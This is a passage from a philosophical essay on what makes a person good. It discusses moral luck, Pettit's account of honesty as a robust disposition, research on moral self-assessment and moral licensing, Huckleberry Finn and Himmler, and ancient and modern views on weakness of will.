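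Kant's condition about means gives a better answer. Someone who uses every means in their control will find out whether those means are working. Ruth could easily have found out but didn't, so her repeated failures count against her as evidence that she took less care than she could have. A doctor who never asks why his patients keep getting worse does not care enough about curing them, however warmly he feels towards them.

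Suppose instead that Ruth notices the problem, takes advice, practises, and still sounds cold whenever she has to give bad news. She might ask a more tactful colleague to talk to the students. If no colleague is available and she does her best, she doesn't seem a worse person than someone with an easier manner. We would prefer to hear bad news from the other professor, but we also prefer doctors with steady hands, and we don't think that makes them better people.

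Morton would resist this way of dividing the cases. He thinks Ruth has all the standard virtues, such as kindness, justice and courage, and that her fault is a specifically moral incompetence. He compares moral competence to riding a unicycle, which takes balance, coordination and timing. Some people have all three and still cannot combine them. Another of his characters, Teresa, withdraws her application for a promotion because a colleague badly wants the job. If she has children to support and he has other chances, she has made a mistake, although she clearly cares.

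Morton anticipates the question of whether people who keep making such mistakes lack a virtue that has no familiar name. Aristotle called something like it practical wisdom and thought that nobody could be fully good without it, so on his view Teresa is not yet fully good. Kant can be more generous to her, provided that she really did think the decision through. They disagree about whether good judgement is part of being good or only a gift that good people need, and the bungler's failures alone do not settle the question.

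### Luck and blame

If Ruth had said the same things to a tougher student, no harm would have followed, and we would probably think less badly of her. The philosopher Thomas Nagel discussed this kind of case in his essay *Moral Luck* (1979). Most people believe that nobody deserves blame for things outside their control, yet we constantly take such things into account when we judge people.

Nagel's simplest cases concern luck in how an action turns out, which philosophers now call resultant luck. Suppose two drivers neglect to have their brakes checked. A child runs into the road in front of one of them, who cannot stop in time and kills the child. Nobody runs in front of the other. The drivers were equally careless, and neither could control whether a child would appear. But we put much more blame on the driver who killed the child, and he will blame himself for the rest of his life.

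Circumstantial luck is luck in the situations people face. Nagel observes that a man who became an officer in a concentration camp might have led a quiet and harmless life if the Nazis had never come to power. A man who left Germany for business reasons in 1930 and lived harmlessly in Argentina might have become a camp officer if he had stayed. We condemn the officer and not the emigrant because we judge people for what they actually do. Nagel sees no easy solution, because luck also affects people's temperaments, and if we disregarded everything luck affects, there might be nothing left to judge.

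Michael Zimmerman, in *Taking Luck Seriously* (2002), replied that we should distinguish how blameworthy a person is from how many things that person is to blame for. Only the driver who hit the child is responsible for a death, but both drivers are equally blameworthy because they took the same risk with the same lack of concern. This account of the two drivers is persuasive because it explains why the one who killed the child must face the child's family and make amends, without implying that the child's running into the road made the driver a worse man.

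Zimmerman applied the same reasoning to circumstances. If the emigrant would freely have done everything the officer did, then he is just as blameworthy as the officer, even though there is nothing he is to blame *for*. Many people will find this incredible, because it implies that a man who has never hurt anyone can be as blameworthy as a murderer, and that all of us may be blameworthy because of what we would have done in situations we will never hear about. There may also be no fact about what the emigrant would freely have done. If he had stayed, by 1943 he would have spent thirteen years with different friends, reading different newspapers and making different decisions.

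Those thirteen years also matter because people partly form their characters by what they choose to do. The two drivers made the same choice, but the officer made many choices that the emigrant never faced. The emigrant may have had no cruelty in him when he sailed, even if he would have acquired it in the camp. To judge how good he was in 1930, we should ask what he would have done with the character he had then, not with the character that years under the Nazis would have given him.

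### What someone would do

In Plato's *Republic*, Glaucon tells a story about a shepherd, usually called Gyges, who serves the king of Lydia. After an earthquake opens the ground, he climbs down and takes a gold ring from a corpse. The ring makes him invisible when he turns it inwards. He gets himself sent to the palace as a messenger, seduces the queen, kills the king with her help and takes the throne.

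Glaucon then imagines two such rings, one for a just man and one for an unjust man, and claims that both men would do the same things. They would take what they wanted from the market and kill anyone they chose. If so, people who behave justly do it only because they are afraid of getting caught. Glaucon does not believe this himself, but he presents this common opinion as strongly as he can so that Socrates will refute it. Socrates eventually concludes that we should act justly whether we have the ring or not. Although nobody has ever owned such a ring, both of them assume that what a man would do with one matters to how just he is now.

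Kant makes the related claim that conformity to the moral law is "contingent and precarious" when people conform for some reason other than the law itself, because that reason will sometimes lead them to act lawfully but more often lead them to break the law. Wood illustrates this with a man who always treats other people however pleases him most at the moment. He is kind on good days and nasty on bad days, and he lacks a good will even on the good days. Wood denies, however, that Kant used imaginary circumstances as a test. Kant's well-known example is a merchant who deals honestly because it is good for business, and Kant never asks what the merchant would do if honesty stopped paying.

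In *Three Mistakes about Doing Good (and Bad)*, Pettit (2018) distinguishes good that depends only on what actually happens from good that also depends on what you would have done in other circumstances. If you return a book as you promised, you have kept your promise, whatever you would have done if it had been raining. But honesty, respect and friendship are what Pettit calls robustly demanding goods. To give someone the benefit of your honesty, you must tell them the truth, and it must be true that you would have told them even if it had been less convenient. Similarly, a friend who does you a favour would still have done it if you had been less charming that day.

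In each case there is a simple benefit, such as truth-telling, and a richer good, such as honesty. A person provides the richer good by actually providing the simple benefit and being disposed to provide it in a certain range of other circumstances.

Everything depends on the range. If it included every circumstance that we can imagine, nobody would be honest, since torture or madness could make anyone lie. Pettit therefore counts only variations on the actual situation that meet three conditions:

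- The considerations that call for honesty are still present. For example, the other person still needs the information.
- Nothing like an excuse has deprived the speaker of the capacity to respond to those considerations.
- No weightier reason stands in the way, as it would if telling the truth endangered someone's life.

An honest person would tell the truth even in circumstances that made it much more burdensome than it actually is. It makes no difference how likely those circumstances are. A friend who would abandon you if you caught a certain rare disease is not much of a friend, even if you will never catch it.

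These limits are sensible but not very precise. An honest person would refuse a bribe of a year's salary, since it only makes honesty more costly. A threat to kill the speaker's children would excuse a lie. It is less clear whether a threat to dismiss someone whose children depend on her wages would excuse one. Pettit relies here on people's ordinary standards for accepting excuses, so a person might count as honest in a forgiving community but not in a strict one. Simonides likewise declined to blame people who gave way to necessity, but he did not explain how strong the necessity has to be.

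### Two truth-tellers

Clara and Bruno have each spent thirty years inspecting houses for prospective buyers, and neither has ever told a client anything false. Clara would report dry rot even if the seller offered her a year's pay to overlook it. Bruno would lie whenever it paid, but it never has, because surveyors in their town who lie are sure to lose their licences, and no seller has offered him enough to make up for that.

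If we judge people by their records, Clara and Bruno are equally honest. This view has some merit, since their clients have received equally accurate reports and an employer choosing between them would have only their records to go on. But it would also make Gyges a just man until the day he found the ring.

If we judge them by their intentions, the answer depends on how much we count as part of an intention. Each of them intends to tell the client about the roof. Fink would ask whether they tell the truth as an end in itself. He says that someone who gives a true but unfavourable opinion of a painting in order to hurt the artist is acting maliciously, not honestly. Bruno tells the truth to keep his licence, so by Fink's standard he isn't acting honestly either. But Fink also thinks that people can choose their intentions even when they cannot choose their motives. If a client asks Bruno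 which way the garden faces, and he has nothing to gain or lose, he might simply try to inform her. He would then be acting honestly, as Clara would, though he would not be an honest man.

A follower of Kant could judge Bruno by the principle he lives by, which is to tell the truth only when it benefits him, rather than by his intention on a particular morning. That clearly distinguishes him from Clara. But the principle also determines what he will do when the truth does not benefit him, so judging him by it is very close to judging him by what he would do in other circumstances.

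Judged by robustness, Clara is honest and Bruno is not, although he has never told a lie. In a review that shares the title of Pettit's 2015 book, *The Robust Demands of the Good*, Hurley explains how Pettit can say this and still agree that both surveyors do the right thing. Pettit uses "act" for what a person does and "action" for the act together with the disposition that produces it. When Clara and Bruno tell a client about the roof, they perform the same act, and it is right. But their actions differ, because Clara is making sure that the client learns the truth and Bruno is looking after himself.

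This seems the best description of the two of them. If one of Bruno's clients found out how he makes his decisions, she would feel she'd had a narrow escape, even though everything he told her was true. This description also allows for degrees. A third surveyor who would lie only for an enormous sum is more honest than Bruno and less honest than Clara.

Pettit notices that honesty and dishonesty are not symmetrical. Bruno is honest with a client only if he would tell her the truth across the whole range of circumstances, but a single lie makes him dishonest with her, even if he would have told the truth had the seller offered him less. Pettit explains that we have standards of honesty and justice mainly because people are inclined to put their own interests first, so people meet the standards by resisting self-interest reliably and breach them by giving in once. He finds the same asymmetry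 in the seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who described a just man as one who takes "all the care he can" that all his actions are just. Like Kant's condition about means, Hobbes's description requires effort, and it seems to leave room for a just man who takes great care and still makes a mistake.

### Is a reliable disposition enough?

Hurley doubts that robustness captures what is valuable about friendship. He imagines that someone has conditioned a stranger, as in *A Clockwork Orange*, to always do him favours. The stranger might be even more reliable than Hurley's friends. Hurley would be glad of the favours, but he would not think he had gained a friend. Similarly, we would not admire a surveyor for her honesty if doctors had made her physically incapable of saying anything false.

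Pettit can exclude these cases because he says that an honest person acts in response to the reasons for being honest, and the conditioned surveyor doesn't respond to reasons at all. Clara is better than her because Clara cares whether the client learns the truth. Reliability can't be what makes Clara better, since the conditioned surveyor is at least as reliable. Clara's reliability matters because anyone who cared as much as she does about the client learning the truth would keep telling it even when doing so was against their interests. Robustness therefore seems necessary for honesty, but not sufficient.

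Another of Hurley's objections concerns the weightier reasons that can justify a lie. The more of these reasons we accept, the less it takes to be honest. Pettit, a consequentialist, thinks people should suspend their honest habits when they see signs that honesty would lead them to do wrong. Hurley asks whether those occasions include times when Clara could bring about more truth-telling by deceiving one client. If they do, she would deceive that client, and it is doubtful whether she really has the disposition that made her honest.

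Andrić (2019), in *Consequentialism and Robust Goods*, argues that Pettit's theory of value implies very implausible judgements about what is valuable. It is easy to think of possible examples. Suppose that Clara and Bruno could each write the same true report for the same client, who will never know the difference, and that nobody will ever offer either of them a bribe. If honesty is a further good that Clara brings about, more good comes of hiring her. A consequentialist who gives that further good enough weight might even prefer one report from Clara to two equally useful reports from Bruno, although this would leave another family without the information they needed.

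Pettit had answered other critics of his book in 2018, some of whom thought he was claiming that we value other people's honesty and love as a means of protecting ourselves. He replied that we value these things for their own sake, and that he had appealed to protection only to explain why we care about what people would do in very unlikely circumstances. We want to make natural dangers less probable, which is why we get vaccinated. When a danger comes from another person's free choice, we also want security against that person's whims and weaknesses. Clara's clients have this security because she does not calculate, case by case, whether lying would benefit her.

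Critics also pointed out that people can lose or abandon their dispositions, so nobody is ever completely secure. Pettit accepted this, but replied that Clara's honesty can protect a client today even if it does not last. These replies show that he does not treat honesty as a kind of insurance, but they do not resolve the worry about counting it as an extra good. In *A Morality Fit for Humans* (2023), he still held that consequentialists can accommodate our ordinary moral psychology if they adopt a richer theory of value than utilitarianism's.

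Whatever the outcome of that dispute, someone can think Clara is a better person than Bruno without thinking that her honesty adds to the total good in the world. The first claim is about how good she is, and the second is about how good the results of her actions are. Andrić's objection is to a theory of value, and it does not affect the comparison between the two surveyors.

The comparison also holds after they retire. Pettit told his critics that a gold-digger who sponges on a rich man is still disposed to do so after the man has lost his money. In the same way, Clara will still be honest when nobody asks her about houses any more, and Bruno will still be someone who would lie if it paid. He may never find this out. Kant doubted that people can be certain of their own motives, and Bruno may sincerely believe he has been honest for thirty years.

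## Does it count that someone believes or says they are good?

Bruno's belief that he is honest could matter in three ways. It could be evidence that he is honest. It could be part of being honest, so that nobody could be fully honest without believing they were. Or it could change how he behaves, by giving him something to live up to or an excuse to relax. A belief can do some of these without the others. For example, a patient's belief that she is well is some evidence that she is, and may help her recover, but it isn't part of being well.

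### Can people see their own motives?

On Kant's view, Bruno can never be certain why he tells the truth, even though he can look inward and his clients cannot. The second section of the *Groundwork*, which an older translation calls *Fundamental Principles of the Metaphysics of Morals*, begins by arguing that we can never "get completely behind the secret springs of action". The moral worth of an action depends on the principle behind it, and nobody can see a principle. A man who has made a great sacrifice may examine himself closely and find no motive strong enough to explain it except duty. He still cannot conclude that duty moved him, because the real motive may have been a secret impulse of self-love that looked like duty. He also has a reason to stop searching early, since people like to credit themselves with nobler motives than they have.

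This rules out certainty but not reasonable confidence. If Clara loses a friend and a fee by reporting dry rot, self-love is a possible but poor explanation. Kant also says that whenever we look closely at what people do, we find "the dear self". That claim about human nature needs separate support, since a hidden motive might just as well be a good one.

Kant did not think these doubts excused anyone. He writes that even if there had never been a sincere friend, reason would still require everyone to be sincere in friendship.

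### How people rate themselves

Most people do not seem to share Kant's doubts about themselves. *The Prospects and Challenges of Measuring a Person's Overall Moral Goodness* (Sun and Schwitzgebel, 2025) describes a study in which Constantine Sedikides and colleagues (2014) asked fewer than a hundred inmates of an English prison to compare themselves with other people. The prisoners rated themselves as more moral, kind, honest, trustworthy and dependable than the average member of the community, and about as law-abiding. It is hard to believe that prisoners as a group are more honest than everyone else, though some of them may have been right about themselves, since a man can rob a shop and still be kinder than his neighbours.

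People outside prison flatter themselves too. In *The Illusion of Moral Superiority* (2017), Ben Tappin and Ryan McKay asked 270 people to rate themselves and the average person on traits related to morality, sociability and competence. A gap between the two ratings can be reasonable, because people know a lot about themselves and very little about "the average person", so they may sensibly rate the average person more cautiously. Tappin and McKay estimated how much of the gap this could justify and counted the rest as irrational. Almost everyone had some irrational gap, and it was largest for the moral traits. The study had no independent measure of how good the participants were, so it cannot show whose self-ratings were least accurate.

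If everyone exaggerated by the same amount, we could still use self-ratings to tell better people from worse ones. Sun and Schwitzgebel doubt that we can. They suspect that better people sometimes give themselves *lower* marks than worse people do, and they suggest several reasons:

- Good people may be readier to admit their faults.
- Recognizing a fault can take moral knowledge. Someone who knows little about sexism may think himself entirely free of it, while someone who has thought hard about it, and is less sexist as a result, still notices traces in himself.
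- Good people may measure themselves against a higher standard. Schwitzgebel has argued elsewhere that most people aim only to be about as good as those around them.
- Humility, which many people count as a virtue, sits badly with high self-praise.

Sun and Schwitzgebel present these reasons as speculation, and the example of the prisoners is consistent with them but doesn't prove them. But if even some of the reasons are right, a person's very high opinion of their own goodness is poor evidence that they are good.

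In *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (2014), Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust tested whether people who think about morality for a living behave better than others. They surveyed 198 professors of ethics, 208 other philosophers and 208 professors in other subjects about eight matters, including voting, giving to charity, keeping in touch with one's mother and answering students' emails. For some of these, they could also check what the professors did. The ethicists held stricter views on some issues, but they did not behave clearly better than both other groups on any of the eight. Sixty per cent of the ethicists thought it morally bad to eat the meat of mammals regularly, compared with 45 per cent of the other philosophers and 19 per cent of the remaining professors. But 37 per cent of the ethicists had eaten such meat at their last evening meal, compared with 33 per cent of the other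 philosophers and 45 per cent of the remaining professors.

An ethicist who condemns eating meat but eats it anyway is not necessarily claiming to be good, and may freely admit the failing. Much of the evidence about behaviour was also self-reported, so the comparison would be unfair to the ethicists if they were more candid than their colleagues. The study does show that holding people to a demanding standard is weak evidence of meeting it. The ethicists' opinions on charity were less closely related to what they said they gave than was the case in either other group, although their opinions on voting were more closely related to their conduct.

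### Why goodness is hard to measure

All these studies would be easier to interpret if we could compare what people say about themselves with how good they are. Sun and Schwitzgebel imagine a "moralometer" that would measure a person's overall goodness compared with other people's. It would work only if there are facts about how good people are overall. It would also have to pick out the right traits, weight them correctly, and apply in the same way to everyone.

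If a researcher asks "How moral are you?" and lets people decide what the question means, activists on opposite sides of the abortion debate may each rate themselves highly for conduct that the other side condemns. Adolf Eichmann, too, seems to have thought well of his fellow Nazis. A researcher who uses a fixed list of virtues instead has to defend that list, and moral philosophers still disagree about what belongs on it.

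It is also hard to weigh virtues against each other. Sun and Schwitzgebel ask whether Tara, who is stingy but fair, is a better person than Nicholle, who is generous but plays favourites. There may be no right answer, because fairness and generosity can't be measured on a common scale. They think rough comparisons are still possible, just as most people would accept a scratched finger for a million dollars without knowing exactly how much money their health is worth. For example, Stalin was a worse man than Martin Luther King Jr., whatever their individual virtues and vices.

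A researcher who had settled these questions would still need someone to rate how good people are. We know far more about our own thoughts and motives than anyone else, but we also have the most to lose from an honest answer. Sun and Schwitzgebel cite a study in which people who took a personality test as part of a job application scored much higher on sincerity and fairness than people who took it only for research. Our friends have less at stake, but they see only part of our lives, and on average they describe us even more favourably than we describe ourselves. The ideal judge would know us well but not particularly like us, and few people can find one.

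Watching what people do avoids the problem of self-flattery, but observers can still misread motives. In experiments, researchers often treat people as selfish if they keep money they could have donated. Yet in one study that Sun and Schwitzgebel cite, 47 per cent of online workers gave financial need as their main reason for keeping a bonus. An observer would also see no difference between Clara and Bruno. Self-reports have an advantage here because researchers can ask people about their motives and about situations that never arise. In one widely used personality test, people are asked whether they would steal a million dollars if they could never get caught, which is close to Glaucon's story of the ring. But Bruno might sincerely answer no and be mistaken about what he would do.

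People and their friends are each biased in their own way, so it makes sense to look at where they agree. Victoria Pringle, Jessie Sun and Erika Carlson did this in two studies, which Kara-Yakoubian (2024) describes in *Moral character is shaped by self-view, reputation, and shared perceptions*. In the first, 266 students at the University of Toronto Mississauga and people close to them rated the students' fairness, honesty, loyalty, trustworthiness and kindness. After allowing for the general tendency to describe people favourably, the researchers separated what both sides saw from what only one side saw. The shared view accounted for less than a fifth of the impressions, and the students' private view of themselves for about a quarter. What only the acquaintances saw contributed much less.

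In the second study, 192 people each came to a laboratory with someone who knew them well and played a game in which players decide how much money to put into a common fund. The overlap was again small, but people who were rated as moral both by themselves and by the person who knew them tended to contribute more. So a good opinion of yourself is better evidence when people who know you share it. It is still not conclusive, because friends often resemble each other, and Sun and Schwitzgebel point out that the people vouching for a Nazi may be Nazis too.

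### Huckleberry Finn and Heinrich Himmler

Self-knowledge could be part of goodness even if it is rare. Aristotle admired the great-souled man, who thinks himself worthy of great things and is right. If a fully good person must know that they are good, then someone who thinks they are wicked cannot be fully good, even if they are wrong about being wicked.

Huckleberry Finn is the standard test case. In Twain's novel, Huck travels down the Mississippi on a raft with Jim, who has escaped from slavery. As they get closer to free territory, Jim talks about buying his wife's freedom, and about stealing their two children if their owner will not sell them. This appals Huck, because the owner has never done him any harm. He sets off in a canoe to turn Jim in, and Jim calls after him that he is the only friend Jim has. Two men looking for runaway slaves stop Huck and ask whether the man on his raft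 is white or black. Huck says the man is white, and lets them think the man has smallpox to keep them away. Afterwards he feels bad, because he is sure he has done wrong.

Jonathan Bennett, in *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn* (1974), sees this episode as a conflict between sympathy and a bad morality. The reasons Huck can put into words, such as that Jim is someone's property and that Jim's owner has been kind to Huck, all favour handing Jim over. Against them Huck has only his feelings for Jim, which he cannot turn into an argument. So when he lies to the men, he acts against his own judgement, which philosophers call weakness of will. Bennett is glad that Huck was weak. Huck decides that morality is too much trouble and that in future he will do whatever comes handiest. Bennett thinks he should have kept his conscience and corrected its principles in the light of his sympathies.

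Bennett's contrasting case is Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS. At Posen on 4 October 1943, Himmler spoke to senior SS officers about the murder of the Jews. He compared it with the order to shoot their own comrades in 1934, when, as *Himmler's Posen speech* quotes him, "we did not hesitate to do our duty". He told them that they had seen the corpses lying in heaps and had remained decent men. In another speech, printed as *Moral Dilemmas* (1995), he called "the Jewish issue" the most difficult of his life. Bennett believes that Himmler felt some sympathy for his victims but overrode it for the sake of his principles. If so, Himmler is the opposite of Huck, whose conscience was also bad but whose sympathy overrode it.

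Himmler's speeches are weak evidence that he felt sympathy for his victims. He was speaking to men whose loyalty he needed, and he dwelt on the killers' hardship. Bennett also relies on reports that the work made Himmler ill, but people can feel sick at killing without caring about the people they kill. Whether or not he felt sympathy, he believed that he and his men were decent when they were not, so believing that you are good is not enough to make you good.

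Huck's case raises the harder question of whether the belief is necessary, and the answer depends partly on why he protected Jim. Bennett admits that sympathy can mislead. A parent may feel so sorry for a child who is afraid of an injection that the child never gets the medicine. If Huck merely acted on a pang of feeling, he was lucky that it led him to do the right thing, and he deserves only limited credit.

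Nomy Arpaly thinks Huck deserves much more credit. In *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003), she argues that he has slowly come to see Jim as a person like himself. They have shared a raft, Jim has told him his hopes and fears, and Huck has apologized to him for a cruel trick. Huck never concludes that Jim is his equal, and would reject the conclusion if someone put it to him, but seeing Jim this way has changed what he notices and how he responds. He finds he cannot betray Jim because of Jim's humanity, which is also what would make the betrayal wrong. For Arpaly, an act has moral worth when a person does it for the reasons that make it right, whether or not the person knows that they make it right.

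Twain gives Arpaly some support. Later in the book, Huck writes a letter telling Jim's owner where Jim is, and feels washed clean of sin. Then he remembers how Jim used to take Huck's turn on watch to let him sleep, and he tears the letter up and decides to go to hell. Jim is not there to plead with him, so Huck isn't just reacting to someone's distress. But Huck never questions slavery itself. Near the end, Tom Sawyer keeps Jim locked in a hut for weeks to make the escape more romantic, and Huck goes along with it. He would surely have objected if he had fully seen Jim as a person.

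Huck is therefore not good in Aristotle's sense, since he lacks the knowledge that Aristotle required. But his case shows that people can be wrong about their own goodness. Kant warned that self-love can look like duty. Huck has the opposite problem, because his concern for another person looks to him like weakness and sin. He knows what he did and roughly why, but he misjudges its worth. Correcting that mistake would change his opinion of himself, but not why he lied to the two men.

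Even if Huck's case tells us nothing about truly good people, because they would not make his mistake about morality, good people can still misjudge themselves. A nurse with sound principles may lie awake over every patient she might have comforted better, and believe she is less kind than her colleagues when she is kinder than any of them. Knowing the truth would make her happier, but it is hard to see how it would make her a better person.

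How people come to think well of themselves is a separate question. Ruth, Morton's professor, was so confident in her own kindness that she didn't notice her failures, and that confidence was itself a fault.

### Does caring about being good make people better?

A person's view of themselves could also affect what they do next. Psychologists call the importance of being a moral person to someone's sense of who they are *moral identity*. *Does moral identity effectively predict moral behavior?* (Hertz and Krettenauer, 2016) combined 111 studies and found a correlation of 0.22 between moral identity and moral behaviour. This modest link would account for about 5 per cent of the differences in how people behave. It was about the same for helping others as for refraining from harm, and moral identity predicted behaviour no better than other psychological traits do.

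The link was 0.25 when people reported both their identity and their behaviour, and 0.21 when someone else observed or reported the behaviour, so it does not seem to come only from people describing themselves favourably twice. *Are Free Will Believers Nicer People?* also found that people with a stronger moral identity gave more and cheated less in behavioural tasks. *Do ethics matter?* gives a much higher figure, 0.51, but only for being a good colleague, which is a narrow kind of goodness.

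These studies do not show that believing you are good makes you behave well. In the most common questionnaire, people rate how strongly they want to have nine traits, such as honesty and kindness. Someone can want these traits very much and still think they fall far short, as the nurse does. A correlation also does not show that moral identity causes good behaviour, since people may come to care about being moral because they already behave well. The correlation was only 0.11 in the studies that measured moral identity indirectly or tried to bring it to people's minds before they acted.

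*Moral licensing* is the contrary idea that people who have shown they are good feel free to behave worse. Ferguson, Kaufmann and colleagues (2024), in *Influences of Past Moral Behavior on Future Behavior*, trace its prominence to experiments that Benoît Monin and Dale Miller published in 2001. Participants who had the chance to reject openly prejudiced statements were afterwards more willing to discriminate in an imaginary hiring decision. The difference was large, at 0.87 standard deviations, but fell to 0.15 when many laboratories repeated the experiment together.

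In an experiment by Sonya Sachdeva and colleagues (2009), people who wrote about their own good traits then gave less to charity. *Three Attempts to Replicate the Moral Licensing Effect* repeated this with 105 students, then 150, then 940 people online, and did not find the effect in any of the three attempts.

Single failures matter less than the whole body of research, but researchers and journals are more likely to publish experiments that work, so an average of published results tends to be too high. Statisticians can estimate how many disappointing results are missing and correct for them, though different methods give different answers. Kuper and Bott (2019), in *Has the evidence for moral licensing been inflated by publication bias?*, did this for earlier collections of studies, including *A meta-analytic review of moral licensing* (2015). Ferguson and colleagues analysed 217 results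 from about 31,000 people. Rotella, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Observation Moderates the Moral Licensing Effect*, examined whether being watched changed the effect. The table gives the effects in standard deviations.

| What the studies tested | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing in general (*A meta-analytic review of moral licensing*, corrected by Kuper and Bott) | 0.31 | 0.18 or −0.05, depending on the method |
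| Licensing, when people could go on to do something bad (Ferguson and colleagues) | 0.25 | about zero |
| Licensing, when others clearly observed the participants (Rotella and colleagues) | 0.65 | 0.51 |
| The opposite effect, when people agreed to a small request for help and then faced a larger one (Ferguson and colleagues) | 0.44 | 0.47 |

The best-supported effect is that people who have agreed to a small request for help are more likely to agree to a bigger one. One explanation is that they have come to see themselves as helpful, but they may also find it awkward to refuse someone they have just said yes to. If the self-image explanation is right, the first act should have more influence when it takes more effort or resembles the second. Ferguson and colleagues tested both predictions and found support for neither. Prompting people to think about what kind of person they were, instead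 of about something they had done, had no reliable effect in either direction.

Donnelly, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Moral Licensing*, avoided the problem of missing results by repeating published studies chosen at random. They registered their plans in advance and used samples two and a half times as large as the originals. Licensing had appeared in 73 per cent of the original findings but appeared in 8 per cent of the 25 new ones. Another 20 per cent of the new findings showed people behaving better after a good deed, and 72 per cent showed no effect.

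They ran all these experiments online, however, and Rotella and colleagues think that licensing needs an audience. In their analysis, the effect disappeared after correction when nobody was clearly watching. They suggest that winning a good reputation takes more than keeping one, so people who have already impressed an observer can do a little less. This would explain why the online experiments failed, but it rests on only 11 results from 546 people, and the range of plausible values for the corrected effect extends down to zero.

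If they are right, being well thought of by others licenses people to behave badly, and there is no good evidence that privately thinking well of oneself does the same. This is a reason to be somewhat cautious about people who announce their own goodness. *Licensing via Credentials* mentions evidence that people who expect to do something dubious display their good morals beforehand, or even exaggerate them. But many results in this field have shrunk or vanished, so it would be unfair to suspect someone just for saying they are honest.

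## Can a good person be tempted or argued into doing wrong?

Someone can sincerely believe that they would refuse a bribe, and then take the first one they are offered. In Plato's *Protagoras*, Socrates says that nothing can sway a person who really knows what is good and what is bad, and Protagoras agrees. Socrates complains that most people think of knowledge as a slave, which passion, pleasure, pain, love or fear can drag about. They believe that someone can know what is best, be free to do it, and still do something else because pleasure overcomes them.

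In Simonides' line praising people who willingly do nothing shameful, Socrates insists that "willingly" goes with "I praise", because he is sure that no wise man thinks anybody does wrong willingly.

### Overcome by pleasure

Socrates starts from what people mean when they say that pleasure overcame someone, such as a man who drinks too much though he knows it is bad for him. The drinking is bad because it later makes him ill or poor, which is painful, and not because he enjoys it at the time. In the same way, people call surgery and military service good, though they hurt, because they lead to health and safety. Socrates concludes that most people have no standard of good and bad except pleasure and pain in the long run.

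If pleasure and good are the same, Socrates can replace "pleasure" with "good" in the common explanation that people knowingly do wrong because pleasure overcomes them. The explanation then becomes absurd, because it says that a man does something bad, knowing that it is bad, because something good overcame him. The good must also be too small to justify the bad, or he would have made no mistake. So he has accepted a large evil for a small good, and Socrates thinks nobody who saw their true sizes would do that. Pleasures, like objects, look larger when they are close, and the man lacked the art of measuring them, so Socrates concludes that what people call being overcome by pleasure is ignorance.

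Socrates needs his opponents to agree that pleasure is the only good, and many would not. A husband may think an affair wrong because it betrays his wife, even if she would never find out. Socrates also assumes that people always go after what they believe to be better, which his opponents deny. A smoker may know exactly how high his risk of lung cancer is and light a cigarette anyway, and measuring it better would not help him. But Socrates is right about many lapses. People who resolve in the morning not to drink often change their minds when the bottle is on the table, and change them back the next day.

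### Temperance, continence and weakness of will

Aristotle, in Book VII of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, objected that Socrates' view "plainly contradicts the observed facts". A man who gives way to passion does not think he ought to before it comes over him. Aristotle distinguished people by what they want and think as well as by what they do, so two people who act alike can differ in character. Suppose four guests have to drive home from a party, and the host offers each of them a third glass of wine. The *temperate* guest doesn't want it and refuses. The *continent* guest would love it, but refuses because he is driving. The *weak-willed* guest also thinks he ought to refuse, but drinks it. The *self-indulgent* guest drinks it because he thinks people should always take the pleasure in front of them.

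Aristotle thought much better of the weak-willed man than of the self-indulgent one. He compared the weak-willed man to a city that has good laws but doesn't use them, and the wicked man to one that uses bad laws. The weak-willed man regrets what he did, and his badness is intermittent. He still knows what he ought to aim at, so he is only "half-wicked". Aristotle was even more lenient about anger. An angry man listens to reason but mishears it, like a hasty servant who runs off before hearing the whole order.

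Aristotle thought people can act against what they know because they can have knowledge without using it. A guest may know that drivers shouldn't have a third glass of wine, but be thinking about how good the wine is. He may even say "I really shouldn't" as he reaches for it. Aristotle thought saying this proves nothing, since drunk people can recite the verses of Empedocles, and beginners can repeat the phrases of a science they don't yet understand. He therefore allowed that Socrates had a point, because passion overcomes only a person's grasp of the particular thing before him, not his general knowledge of how to live.

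This account describes absent-minded and excited lapses well. It is less convincing about people who knowingly give in to temptation, and Aristotle himself says that some people deliberate, reach the right conclusion and then fail to act on it.

Aristotle's account implies that a fully good person never lapses. Such a person has practical wisdom, which includes being able to act on what one knows, so nobody can be both practically wise and weak-willed. This makes the claim nearly true by definition, but Aristotle did not expect most people to meet the standard. He placed them somewhere between continence and weakness. He was also not surprised when violent pain or pleasure defeats someone, and was ready to pardon a person who put up a fight, as Philoctetes does in a lost play after a snake bites him. He thought people deserve blame when they give way to things that most people can resist.

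### Silencing temptation

It is not obvious why a good person should feel no temptation. The temperate guest may like wine, so she seems to have a reason to accept the glass and a better reason to refuse it. McDowell (1979) argued in *Virtue and Reason* that if good people weighed reasons in this way, nobody could tell virtue from continence. If a soldier who must hold his post under fire counts the danger as a reason to run, there seems to be no reason why he wouldn't also feel an inclination to run, as strong as he thinks the reason is. He will stay if he always acts on the better reason, but then nothing distinguishes the brave man from the man who masters his fear.

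McDowell argues that the brave man's reason for staying in danger *silences* the risk to his life. In that situation, he doesn't weigh the risk or see it as any reason to leave. He still cares about his life, and in other circumstances the same risk would be an excellent reason to go.

Like Socrates, McDowell thinks that virtue is a kind of knowledge. A kind person is reliably sensitive to what kindness requires, and doesn't need a further incentive, such as a good reputation, to do it. One might object that a weak-willed person could see what the kind person sees and still not act. McDowell replies that weak-willed people never see it quite clearly, because a contrary desire clouds their view. The same goes for the continent person, who does what is right but feels a pull that the virtuous person doesn't feel. Bakhurst (2022), in *Categorical Moral Requirements*, finds the idea of silencing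 already in a 1978 essay, where McDowell argued against the philosopher Philippa Foot that moral reasons do not depend on what a person happens to want.

McDowell's claim could mean that the good person feels no pull towards the wrong act, or that she sees no reason for it. It is easier to believe that she feels no pull. Suppose the woman at the river misses her daughter's wedding because she stopped to rescue the drowning man. She may not have hesitated, but she can still think she lost something important, and cry about it on the way home. If the wedding gave her no reason to walk on, it is hard to say what she gave up.

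Some philosophers therefore drop silencing and say that virtue differs from self-control only in that the virtuous person feels no conflict. *Silencing, Psychological Conflict, and the Distinction between Virtue and Self-Control* argues that this criticism of McDowell is at most half right. If the woman can feel the loss of the wedding, she may feel it keenly while she is still wading in, and then she looks rather like someone controlling herself.

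### Virtue as strength

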